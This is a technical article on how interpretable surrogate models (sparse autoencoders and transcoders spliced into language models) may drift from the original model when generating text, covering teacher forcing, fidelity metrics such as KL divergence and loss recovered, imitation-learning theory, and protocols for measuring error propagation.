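# Exposure bias and compounding error when interpretable surrogate models generate text

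## Surrogates, teacher forcing and free generation

Exposure bias is a mismatch between the text a language model was trained on and the text it produces when it runs on its own output. This mismatch may lead to compounding error, in which an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later step and makes further mistakes more likely. Both ideas come from research on text generation and imitation learning. They also apply to interpretable surrogates, which are newer. To build one, researchers take a language model (the original model) and replace some of its internal parts with sparser parts that people find easier to read. They usually check the result, a spliced surrogate, by having it predict the next word of existing text. This check is quick, but it never feeds the surrogate's own predictions back in as input.

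Researchers use a surrogate to learn about the original network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count "proxy fidelity" among the field's open problems, because two networks can give the same outputs by different computations, so a finding about the surrogate may be false of the original. When the surrogate generates text, its outputs may also stop matching the original's after a while. This problem is hard to avoid when the behaviour being studied exists only in generated text. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, for instance, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) looked for what makes reasoning models break off with words such as "wait" in answers thousands of tokens long.

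### From a context to the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens so far form the context. From the context the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work this through for the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

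To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the next distribution is the one for "So long and thanks for all". Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, each new token depends on the tokens generated before it. The number of tokens generated is the horizon, $T$.

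Between context and logits, the network carries a vector of numbers, an activation, for each token position. Every layer $\ell$ adds to that vector twice:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Both add their outputs to a running sum, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The network computes its logits from the final value of this sum.

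### Sparse replacements

Single neurons in such a network tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its output vector has many more entries than $h$, and training penalises activity so that only a few are nonzero at any position. Each entry is a feature, and ideally a person can say what it responds to. The reconstruction error is the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$.

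A transcoder has the same form and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to take the input $x$ of an MLP and approximate the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains why a transcoder's task is harder than an SAE's. An SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct and only needs to find a sparse code for it, while a transcoder has to approximate a nonlinear computation without being given the result. The transcoder can therefore stand in for part of the model's processing, whereas an SAE stands in for a stored result.

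Splicing puts the replacement into the running network. With a transcoder at layer $\ell$, the second equation of that layer becomes $\hat h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{TC}_\ell(h'_\ell)$. An SAE on the residual stream overwrites $h_\ell$ with $\hat h_\ell$. Every later layer keeps its original weights but receives an input altered by the reconstruction error, so the logits shift. The splice acts at every position, so attention in later layers also uses altered vectors for earlier tokens.

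Researchers often splice in more than one replacement. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoders whose features can write to every later layer, and left attention in place. The surrogate's top-ranked token matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt more exactly, they froze the original's attention patterns and normalisation factors and added error terms, which are stored corrections for the reconstruction error. With these changes, the surrogate matches the original perfectly on that prompt. Error terms don't help with new text, because a newly generated token has no stored correction. Computing one at each step would mean running the original too, and the original would then in effect be choosing the tokens. A surrogate that generates freely therefore has to do so with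 its errors uncorrected.

### One different word

Dunefsky and colleagues describe the usual test of a splice. They run the original model over a large text dataset and record its average next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that came next. Then they swap in the transcoder, run the same text again and take the difference in loss. This is teacher forcing, because the next context always contains the token from the dataset, whatever the model would have produced.

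Suppose the original model and its surrogate each predict the sentence "The soup was cold so he sent it back", with each word as a token. After "The soup was", the original ranks "cold" first and the surrogate ranks "hot" first, but they agree at all other positions. Under teacher forcing, the surrogate still reads "cold" next, so its choice of "hot" doesn't affect its later predictions. The models agree on seven of the eight predictions after the opening word.

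When the surrogate generates greedily from "The soup was", it appends "hot", so every later context contains a word that was absent from its test contexts. If it continues "so he let it cool", the original might well do the same given "The soup was hot so he". The surrogate's text would then differ from the original's, but the surrogate would have departed from the original only once. If it instead continues "so he heated it up", to which the original would give little probability after "hot", it disagrees with the original a second time, in a context that exists only because of the first disagreement. This pattern is called compounding error. Distinguishing the two cases requires giving the original the surrogate's context and examining the distribution it computes, since comparing the finished texts is not enough.

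The example involves three possible sources of preceding text:

| Set of contexts | Who produced the preceding text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus contexts | Whoever wrote a fixed body of text, mostly people | The soup was cold so he … |
| Original's contexts | The original model, sampling freely | The soup was cold by the time … |
| Surrogate's contexts | The surrogate, sampling freely | The soup was hot so he … |

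Dunefsky and colleagues tested on contexts from a corpus. Hu and colleagues measured next-token fidelity on five million tokens sampled from the model their surrogates imitate. This is still teacher forcing, because the surrogate predicts each token from text that another model wrote. Hu and colleagues also let their surrogates generate text on reasoning benchmarks, and scored the answers and their length.

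Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that teacher forcing follows from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of each token's probability given the true tokens before it, so training a model to make real text probable means using real contexts. He also distinguishes teacher forcing from exposure bias, which the literature tends to conflate, by treating teacher forcing as the cause, if there is one, and exposure bias as the symptom.

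### Measuring disagreement

Work on surrogates often uses three measures of disagreement with the original model. Suppose only three tokens can follow "The soup was", and we want to compare the original with two possible surrogates, A and B.

| Token | Original | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| hot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the surrogate and the original model rank the same token first. At this position, B agrees with the original model and A does not.

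Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_w |p(w)-q(w)|$$

This is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. TV is the probability that the two models pick different tokens when their random draws are coupled to coincide as often as possible.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from original to surrogate weights the log-ratio of the probabilities by how often the original would produce each token:

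$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

For A this is $0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} + 0$, or about 0.022 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For B it is about 0.32 nats, roughly 14 times as much. KL has no upper bound, whereas total variation cannot exceed 1. If B moved nearly all of its remaining probability for "hot" to "cold", leaving "hot" at 0.001, its total variation would rise only to 0.4, but its KL would rise to 2.1.

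Surrogate A fails on top-1 agreement but is much closer to the original than B by the other measures. Which measure matters depends on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, A immediately departs from the original's choice, while B matches it. With sampling, A behaves almost like the original, while B produces "hot" one time in ten, compared with four in ten for the original.

All of these are measurements at a single context, and a published score is an average over many. Per-token KL, written out, is

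$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big]$$

where $c$ is a context and $D$ the set it comes from. The same surrogate has one per-token KL on corpus contexts, another on the original's and another on its own. Nothing in the definition forces the three to be close.

### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers in robotics and control encountered this problem before language models were large. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes a learner that tries to copy an expert. The action the learner takes in each state influences the next state. In one experiment, the learner used a human player's demonstrations to learn to steer a car in a racing game from screen images.

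The obvious method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in states the expert visited. But when the learner runs on its own, its actions can lead to states the expert rarely visited. For example, a good driver's demonstrations seldom show the view from a car that has drifted towards the verge. Statisticians call this change in inputs between training and use covariate shift. Ross and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the resulting mistakes that grows with the square of the horizon.

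*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) formulates next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The state is the context, the action is the next token, and appending that token gives the next state. Because this transition is deterministic, the choices of token alone determine which states occur once the prompt is fixed. For a spliced surrogate, the expert is the original model and the learner is the surrogate.

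Imitation learning differs from this setting in one respect. It normally deals with two distributions of states, the expert's and the learner's, and takes its demonstrations from the expert. Here the original model is the expert and the surrogate is the learner, but corpus contexts come from neither. People wrote most of that text, and the original model might seldom or never have produced it. A bound that starts from the learner's error on the expert's states therefore requires the surrogate's error on contexts the original model generates, which cannot be inferred from a score on corpus text without further argument.

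Surrogates are an unusually favourable case in two other respects. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, distinguish offline imitation, which learns from recorded demonstrations, from online imitation, in which the learner acts and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached. They note that access to the expert during learning can be costly or infeasible. For a surrogate it is easy, because the original is a program. One pass over a text the surrogate has generated gives the original's distribution at every position, which is much more informative than a single recommended action. That distribution is also the right standard, even on strange text, because the aim is to match the original, not to write well. A faithful surrogate therefore falls into a repetitive loop wherever the original does.

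The learner also starts out with most of the expert's weights. A surrogate with one MLP replaced is otherwise identical to the original. Hu and colleagues went further: they kept a reasoning model's attention layers, replaced its MLPs with those of the base model it was derived from, and trained only the transcoders that supply the difference. Shared weights leave fewer places for error to arise, but they don't guarantee similar behavior. Without the transcoders, the same hybrid showed little sign of reasoning, although every parameter outside the MLPs came from the reasoning model. A sparse replacement also probably cannot represent the original part exactly, and Rohatgi and colleagues find that error grows with length in just this situation, where no setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert.

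Because queries take little compute, researchers could easily measure a surrogate on contexts it generates itself, but they mostly report its performance on a corpus. What can we infer from a good score on corpus contexts about the text the surrogate writes?

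## Reading a teacher-forced fidelity report

Papers on sparse autoencoders and transcoders usually give two or three numbers for how closely the spliced surrogate follows the original model. We need to know what such a number means on the evaluation corpus before asking what it implies about generated text. Six measures are common. They sometimes rank the same surrogates differently, and one makes almost any surrogate look good.

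### Reconstruction error

The simplest measure leaves the model's predictions out altogether. It compares an activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$ or, for a transcoder, the MLP's true output with the transcoder's. Researchers report either the mean squared error or the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides that error by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

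Here $\bar x$ is the average activation. A replacement that reproduces every activation exactly has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the average has an FVU of 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

A few unusual tokens can dominate this ratio. Suppose 999 of 1,000 activations lie at a squared distance of 1 from the average and the last lies at 100,000. An SAE that reproduces the outlier exactly but misses half the variance of the others has an FVU of 499.5/100,999, or about 0.005. It explains 99.5% of the total variance, but its FVU on ordinary tokens is 0.5, about 100 times the total FVU. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports differences of this size. The FVU on content tokens was 92 to 220 times the total FVU, and removing the extreme activations reduced that multiple to about 1.03.

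Reconstruction error also weights every direction equally, although later layers respond to some directions much more than others. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The SAE with about 160 features active per token had slightly lower squared error than the one with about 155 (1.30 against 1.34), but it raised the model's loss slightly more (0.125 nats against 0.116).

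A low reconstruction error is also not good evidence that the features are real. In a synthetic test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights often reach reconstruction scores similar to those for trained networks.

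### Loss on the text

Cross-entropy (CE) is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. The damage done by a splice is then the increase

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\hat x} - \text{CE}_{x}$$

where the subscripts mark whether the later layers receive the reconstruction or the true activation. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 10%, in the geometric mean.

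Many papers convert this into a share of loss recovered (LR). They run the model a third time with the activation set to zero, and use the result as the bottom of the scale:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\hat x}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{x}}$$

Zeroing the activation in the middle of a network destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so the denominator is very large. One of the Pythia SAEs that Yin and colleagues evaluated recovered 94.5% of the loss, with a ΔCE of 0.404 nats. The missing 5.5% corresponds to 0.404 nats, so the denominator is about 7.3 nats. An SAE for GPT-2 small recovered 98.6% with a ΔCE of 0.142 nats, which implies a denominator of about 10 nats. GPT-2 small has a loss of roughly 3 nats on ordinary text, so the zeroed network has a loss of about 13 nats, which is worse than the 10.8 nats from guessing uniformly over its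 50,257 tokens.

A loss recovered of exactly 95% would therefore mean that cross-entropy rises by 0.37 nats in the Pythia model and 0.5 nats in GPT-2 small. The probability of the correct token would fall by 31% in the Pythia model and 39% in GPT-2 small, even though the loss recovered is the same. The measure also makes improvements look smaller. When Yin and colleagues gave the Pythia SAE a trainable activation function and retrained it, ΔCE fell by more than half, to 0.187, while the loss recovered rose by only three points, to 97.5%.

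Some papers report the increase as a percentage of the original loss, which is easy to confuse with the share of loss not recovered. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) spliced replacements for an MLP into Gemma 2 2B and measured the loss on 500,000 tokens of web text. An SAE raised the loss by 1.6%, and a skip transcoder, which has an extra linear path from input to output, raised it by 0.53%. If the original loss were 3 nats, an increase of 1.6% would be about 0.05 nats. For one of the SAEs on Pythia-160m, a loss recovered of 98.4%, which leaves 1.6% unrecovered, meant an increase of 0.116 nats.

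A stricter scale replaces the zeroed network with weaker models. If $L(C)$ is the loss that a model of the same family reaches with training compute $C$, then the pretraining compute recovered is

$$\frac{L^{-1}(\text{CE}_{\hat x})}{C_{\text{original}}}$$

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small ΔCE can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for instance, cutting compute to a tenth would raise loss by only 12%, from 2 nats to 2.24. The best-known compute equivalent dates from 2024, when OpenAI researchers inserted an SAE into GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) recounts that the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That figure is too old to serve as an estimate for current surrogates. Converting ΔCE to compute also requires a scaling curve,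 which few researchers outside the large labs have for the model they study.

Every measure based on cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so it can fail to show how far a surrogate departs from the original. In the soup example, surrogate B gives "cold" a probability of 0.8 where the original gives 0.5. If the corpus continues with "cold", B's loss is 0.47 nats lower than the original's, although B is a poor imitation. Gains like this offset losses elsewhere in the average. If the original had written the text, each next token would be a draw from $p$, and the expected value of $\ln p(w) - \ln q(w)$ would be exactly the KL divergence. But on corpus text, ΔCE can be small or even negative while the KL divergence is large.

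### Agreement with the original's predictions

KL divergence and top-1 agreement compare the surrogate with the original directly, so a lucky error doesn't count in the surrogate's favour. KL is more informative because it uses the whole distribution, but it is fairly insensitive to probability the surrogate places on tokens the original would never generate. Suppose a surrogate moves 5% of every plausible token's probability to such tokens. The KL is only $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats, yet about one in twenty tokens sampled from this surrogate would be one the original would never generate.

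Top-1 agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_w p(w\mid c)=\arg\max_w q(w\mid c)\big\}\Big]$$

Top-1 agreement compares only each model's most likely next token, and its value depends heavily on how many easy tokens the test includes. Ameisen and colleagues measured their replacement model's 50% agreement only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" ones. Excluding the confident predictions makes the test harder, but excluding the original's mistakes probably makes it easier, so we can't convert the 50% into a rate for ordinary text.

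Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a similar surrogate for GPT-2 small, in which a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features replaces the MLPs in all 12 layers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained it on 100 million tokens of web text and reports 59% token accuracy with an average of 79 active features, which it calls consistent with the earlier result. The nine-point difference is not evidence that Goodfire's surrogate is better, since the original models and probably the test tokens differ. But both surrogates would very often choose a different token from the original model under greedy decoding.

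### Tuning a surrogate to its score

Researchers can improve these figures by training directly on the model's output. Chen and colleagues kept an SAE fixed, added small trainable matrices to the other layers' weights, and trained these matrices to minimise the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. With 15 million tokens of training text, this closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, leaving gaps of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. However, the adapted layers are no longer the original's, and part of the improvement may come from later layers learning to compensate for the SAE's mistakes, which does not help explain how the original model computes.

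In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether transcoders are needed. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, about 50 per token, and set the rest to zero. Pruning alone worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B it gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. When they trained a linear map on the pruned output, the KL fell below that of transcoders, although the FVU remained substantially higher than the transcoders'. Further corrections lowered the FVU but left the KL unchanged. The pattern held across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tried. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

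This seems to firmly establish that the two measures can disagree. The ranking of neurons above transcoders is less certain, because the comparison was uneven. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their linear map partly on KL, using the same web corpus they later used to measure KL, and compared it with transcoders that hadn't had this extra training. A transcoder with a similar correction might well do as well as the neurons.

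There is another reason to be cautious about surrogates tuned on the model's final output. In *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) replaced blocks of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter language model with a cheaper module, trained either to reproduce the blocks' output or to lower the next-token loss. On text like the training text, training on next-token loss did better by 0.19 nats per token. Under distribution shift, training to reproduce the blocks' output did better in all nine paired comparisons. Their modules were not sparse surrogates, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the surrogate with the best corpus score could be the wrong choice for generation, where the contexts differ from those in training.

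### Errors that are not noise

Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that later layers don't average out reconstruction error as they might a little random noise in the activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities significantly more. This confirmed an earlier finding that had puzzled interpretability researchers, some of whom called the errors pathological.

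Lee and Heimersheim argue that the random baseline was too easy. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a direction drawn uniformly at random mostly misses the ones that matter. They therefore tried two more realistic kinds of error: the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, and the difference between two artificial vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Errors of equal size in these directions changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, which Lee and Heimersheim don't explain. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, say the effect disappears under the new baselines, which is a little stronger than the data support.

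SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size. But they resemble differences between real activations more than they resemble noise, so anyone who estimates a model's tolerance for these errors by adding uniform random noise will overestimate it.

Large errors also tend to recur in the same contexts, even across SAEs of different sizes. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations. A linear function of the activation predicted between 70% and 95% of the token-to-token variation in error size, and smaller SAEs' errors were good predictors of larger SAEs' errors. The average error over a corpus therefore depends on how often the difficult contexts occur in it. If the surrogate's own text contains more of them, its average error will be higher even if nothing else changes.

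Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to match the original model's output distribution. These have large reconstruction errors but a low KL, so their errors lie in directions to which the model is insensitive. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors without changing their direction, the KL stayed low until the errors reached a length of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is 82. The model is therefore insensitive to these errors only up to a certain length, but this experiment involved stretching errors artificially, not testing the SAEs on new text.

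*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that later layers will absorb mistakes. Real activations sit on plateaus, where a small change barely affects the output, but the synthetic activations that the paper assembled from SAE features had no plateaus. This may not hold for actual reconstructions, but if it does, a spliced surrogate can tolerate less additional error than the original.

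### Questions to ask about a figure

A fidelity figure means little without its experimental design. These questions cover most of what can change it:

- Which text did the researchers use? Scores on web text may not hold for conversations. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on chat data captured a feature for refusing requests, while SAEs trained on a general corpus did not.
- How long were the contexts? Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of each context because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Lee and Heimersheim's sequences were only 128 tokens long. A score on short sequences probably flatters a surrogate that will have to write thousands of tokens.
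- How many layers did they replace? With three SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.55 nats, and with seven, 7.83. Adapting the model brought these down to 2.45 and 2.78. Most published values for SAEs are for a single layer.
- Which positions counted? Shabalin and Piotrowski left out the first two tokens of every sequence, and Ameisen and colleagues filtered by confidence. It also matters whether the splice acted at every position or only at the one being scored.
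- How sparse was the replacement? The SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 99.7% of loss recovered in Yin and colleagues' results had 1,272 features active per token, which is too many for a person to read.
- Did the surrogate have error terms? If so, agreement with the original is automatic.
- Is the figure an average, and how bad is the tail? A mean KL of 0.1 nats could be 0.1 at every position, or 10 at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that their adapters helped most on tokens where the loss was already low, so the average can improve while the worst tokens stay about as bad.

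The main published figures differ on several of these points at once:

| Surrogate | Parts replaced | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | All MLPs | Correct predictions under 80% confidence | 50% top-1 agreement |
| Goodfire, GPT-2 small | All MLPs | Trained on web text; no test filter given | 59% token accuracy |
| Yin and colleagues, Pythia-160m, before retraining | One layer's residual stream | Standard SAE benchmark | +0.404 nats, 94.5% of loss recovered |
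| Chen and colleagues, Gemma 2, after adaptation | One layer's residual stream | One million held-out corpus tokens | +0.01 to 0.17 nats |
| Paulo and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoder | One MLP | 500,000 tokens of web text | +0.53% of the original loss |

### Error terms on a single prompt

The error term for layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ is the part of the MLP's output that the transcoders miss:

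$$e_{\ell,t} = \text{MLP}_\ell(x_{\ell,t}) - \hat y_{\ell,t}$$

where $\hat y_{\ell,t}$ is the transcoders' reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues call the corrected surrogate the local replacement model. Its logits equal the original's by construction, so the match is no evidence that the transcoders are good. If every transcoder output zero, the error terms would simply equal the MLPs' full outputs, and the match would still be perfect.

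The important measure is instead how much of the prediction runs through readable features and how much through the corrections. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that something unexplained at a certain layer affected the answer but cannot trace it further back. A replacement score measures the share of influence that does not pass through these nodes. On 30 prompts, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that one family of transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity, the reverse of their ranking by KL.

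Even a graph with small error terms may describe the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) reports a toy experiment, which Olah calls very preliminary, in which a transcoder was trained to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature dedicated to that point, although the original network treats it like any other. The transcoder's outputs were correct, but it computed them differently from the original, and Olah warns that such substitutes may generalise differently on unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model and observing whether the effects match those the graphs predict. They found general agreement, with some deviations.

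Goodfire could check its transcoder against earlier work by other researchers, who had worked out part of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to that research, certain neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's transcoder contained features that promote large numbers, but the effect of some of them barely depended on the starting year. Such a feature could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. This discrepancy remained even though the local replacement model reproduced the original model's output exactly on each prompt.

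### What each use requires

Whether a teacher-forced score is enough depends on who writes the text in the planned experiment.

| Use | Who writes the text | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution on one prompt, with error terms | The prompt is fixed | Small influence from error terms, and matching interventions on the original |
| Reading features while the original writes | The original | Reconstruction error and accuracy of feature labels on the original's contexts |
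| Removing a feature and scoring the next token | The context is fixed | An effect clearly larger than that of the splice alone |
| Removing a feature and sampling a new continuation | The edited model | Fidelity on the text the edited model writes |
| Running the surrogate in place of the original | The surrogate | Fidelity on the surrogate's contexts |

Teacher-forced evidence is sufficient for the first three. Attribution doesn't change the text. When a researcher reads features while the original model generates text, the SAE receives the model's activations but sends nothing back, so its errors can't affect the next token. The evidence should still come from the kind of text the original model will generate. In a test of a single next token, errors also can't carry over into later tokens. For example, to test steering, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* edits a few features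 and checks whether the model's preference switches between "is" and "are".

Most published surrogates aren't meant to write text, so one could object that the last two rows hardly matter. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, want to understand the original model, and they add error terms because the uncorrected surrogate falls short. It would be unreasonable to demand generation tests from someone who only studies single prompts.

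But several natural uses involve text from outside the corpus. Monitoring a deployed model means reading features on text that model writes, so the surrogate needs to be tested on the original model's text, though not on its own. Removing a feature and then resampling moves further from the corpus, because the edited model now writes the text. If the researcher passes on $x + (\hat x_{\text{edited}} - \hat x)$, the reconstruction error stays in place and the splice itself adds no error, but the edited model may still write text on which nobody has checked what the features mean. If the researcher passes on $\hat x_{\text{edited}}$ alone, the surrogate's errors also affect the text, and the effects of the edit and the splice become hard to separate. Comparing with a surrogate that generates without the edit helps, but the two will soon be writing in different contexts.

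Stand-in experiments depend entirely on generation. Researchers who want to explain a behaviour that emerges over thousands of tokens, as with the transcoder adapters for reasoning models, have to let the surrogate generate those tokens. By Shabalin and Piotrowski's standard, a replacement model should be able to explain behaviour on its own, and perturbing it should have the same effect as perturbing the original. A surrogate that has been run only on text it did not generate has not yet met that standard for behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

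## Separating error inside the forward pass from error fed back through tokens

Compounding error is only one possible cause when a surrogate's text drifts from the original model's. Some error arises inside the forward pass, the single run of the network that turns a context into logits, and would be present regardless of who or what wrote the context. This error accumulates from earlier layers to later ones and, through attention, from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers need to measure it separately because it can look just like compounding error in generated text.

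### Two layers and three tokens

As an example, suppose a two-layer network processes the context "The soup was", and each activation is a single number for simplicity. Transcoders replace both MLPs, and each transcoder's output is 0.1 too high at every position. In layer 2, attention adds the average of the three positions' activations, and the second MLP's output rises by as much as its input does.

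1. In layer 1, attention uses only the token embeddings, so its result is exact. The first transcoder then leaves all three activations 0.1 too high.
2. In layer 2, attention computes a key and a value for each position from these altered activations. The key determines how much weight a later position gives to this one, and the value is what the later position receives. The average is 0.1 too high, so the activation at "was" is now off by 0.2, half from its own position and half from attention.
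3. The second transcoder's input is 0.2 too high, which raises its output by 0.2, and its own error adds 0.1. Together with the 0.2 already in the residual stream, the final activation is off by 0.5.

Two errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.5 before the surrogate generates anything. Real errors point in many directions and partly cancel, so the growth is usually less regular. If the splice acted only at "was", the total would be about 0.37, because attention would pick up a third as much error. In a long context, nearly all of the error that arrives through attention comes from earlier positions.

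An image model gives some evidence that errors at other token positions affect the output. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs with transcoders in CLIP, which classifies images by processing each one as a sequence of patches plus a summary token. Accuracy held up when they replaced the MLP outputs in every layer for the summary token alone, but fell when they replaced them for all tokens. The transcoders explained roughly 85 to 95% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, so moderate errors at many positions were enough to reduce accuracy.

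When a program generates text, it usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the surrogate's altered activations can affect later predictions. This is error inside the forward pass rather than feedback from generated text, and teacher forcing includes it because the stored values depend only on the tokens so far. If we give the surrogate its own finished text in one teacher-forced pass, with the splice active at every position, it computes the same predictions as it did while generating, apart from rounding. Generation differs only in that the surrogate chooses the tokens.

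### Three evaluation protocols

When researchers replace several layers at once, they have to decide what input each replacement receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., Goodfire, 2026) compares three protocols. The single-layer protocol replaces one MLP at a time with a transcoder. The clean-input protocol replaces all of them and gives each transcoder the activation that the original model would have computed. The error-propagating protocol also replaces all of them, but gives each transcoder the activation that the altered network has computed up to that layer.

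In the example, the protocols give different errors for the same two transcoders, assuming that attention always uses the altered activations:

| Protocol | Input to the second transcoder | Final error at "was" |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer, first MLP replaced | No second transcoder | 0.4 |
| Single-layer, second MLP replaced | Exact | 0.1 |
| Clean-input | Exact | 0.3 |
| Error-propagating | 0.2 too high | 0.5 |

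Only the error-propagating protocol matches how a surrogate generates text on its own, because supplying clean inputs or error terms would require running the original model on every new token.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much the choice matters on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained separate sets of transcoders under each protocol, with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer, to minimise the KL divergence between the surrogate's output and the original's. Then they tested the transcoders under the other protocols as well. The original model's loss was 2.71, and these are the increases they report for transcoders that each write to a single layer:

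| Trained under | Tested under | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four inserted together | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | As low as 0.18 |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | As low as 0.32 |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | About 1.6 to 2.2 |

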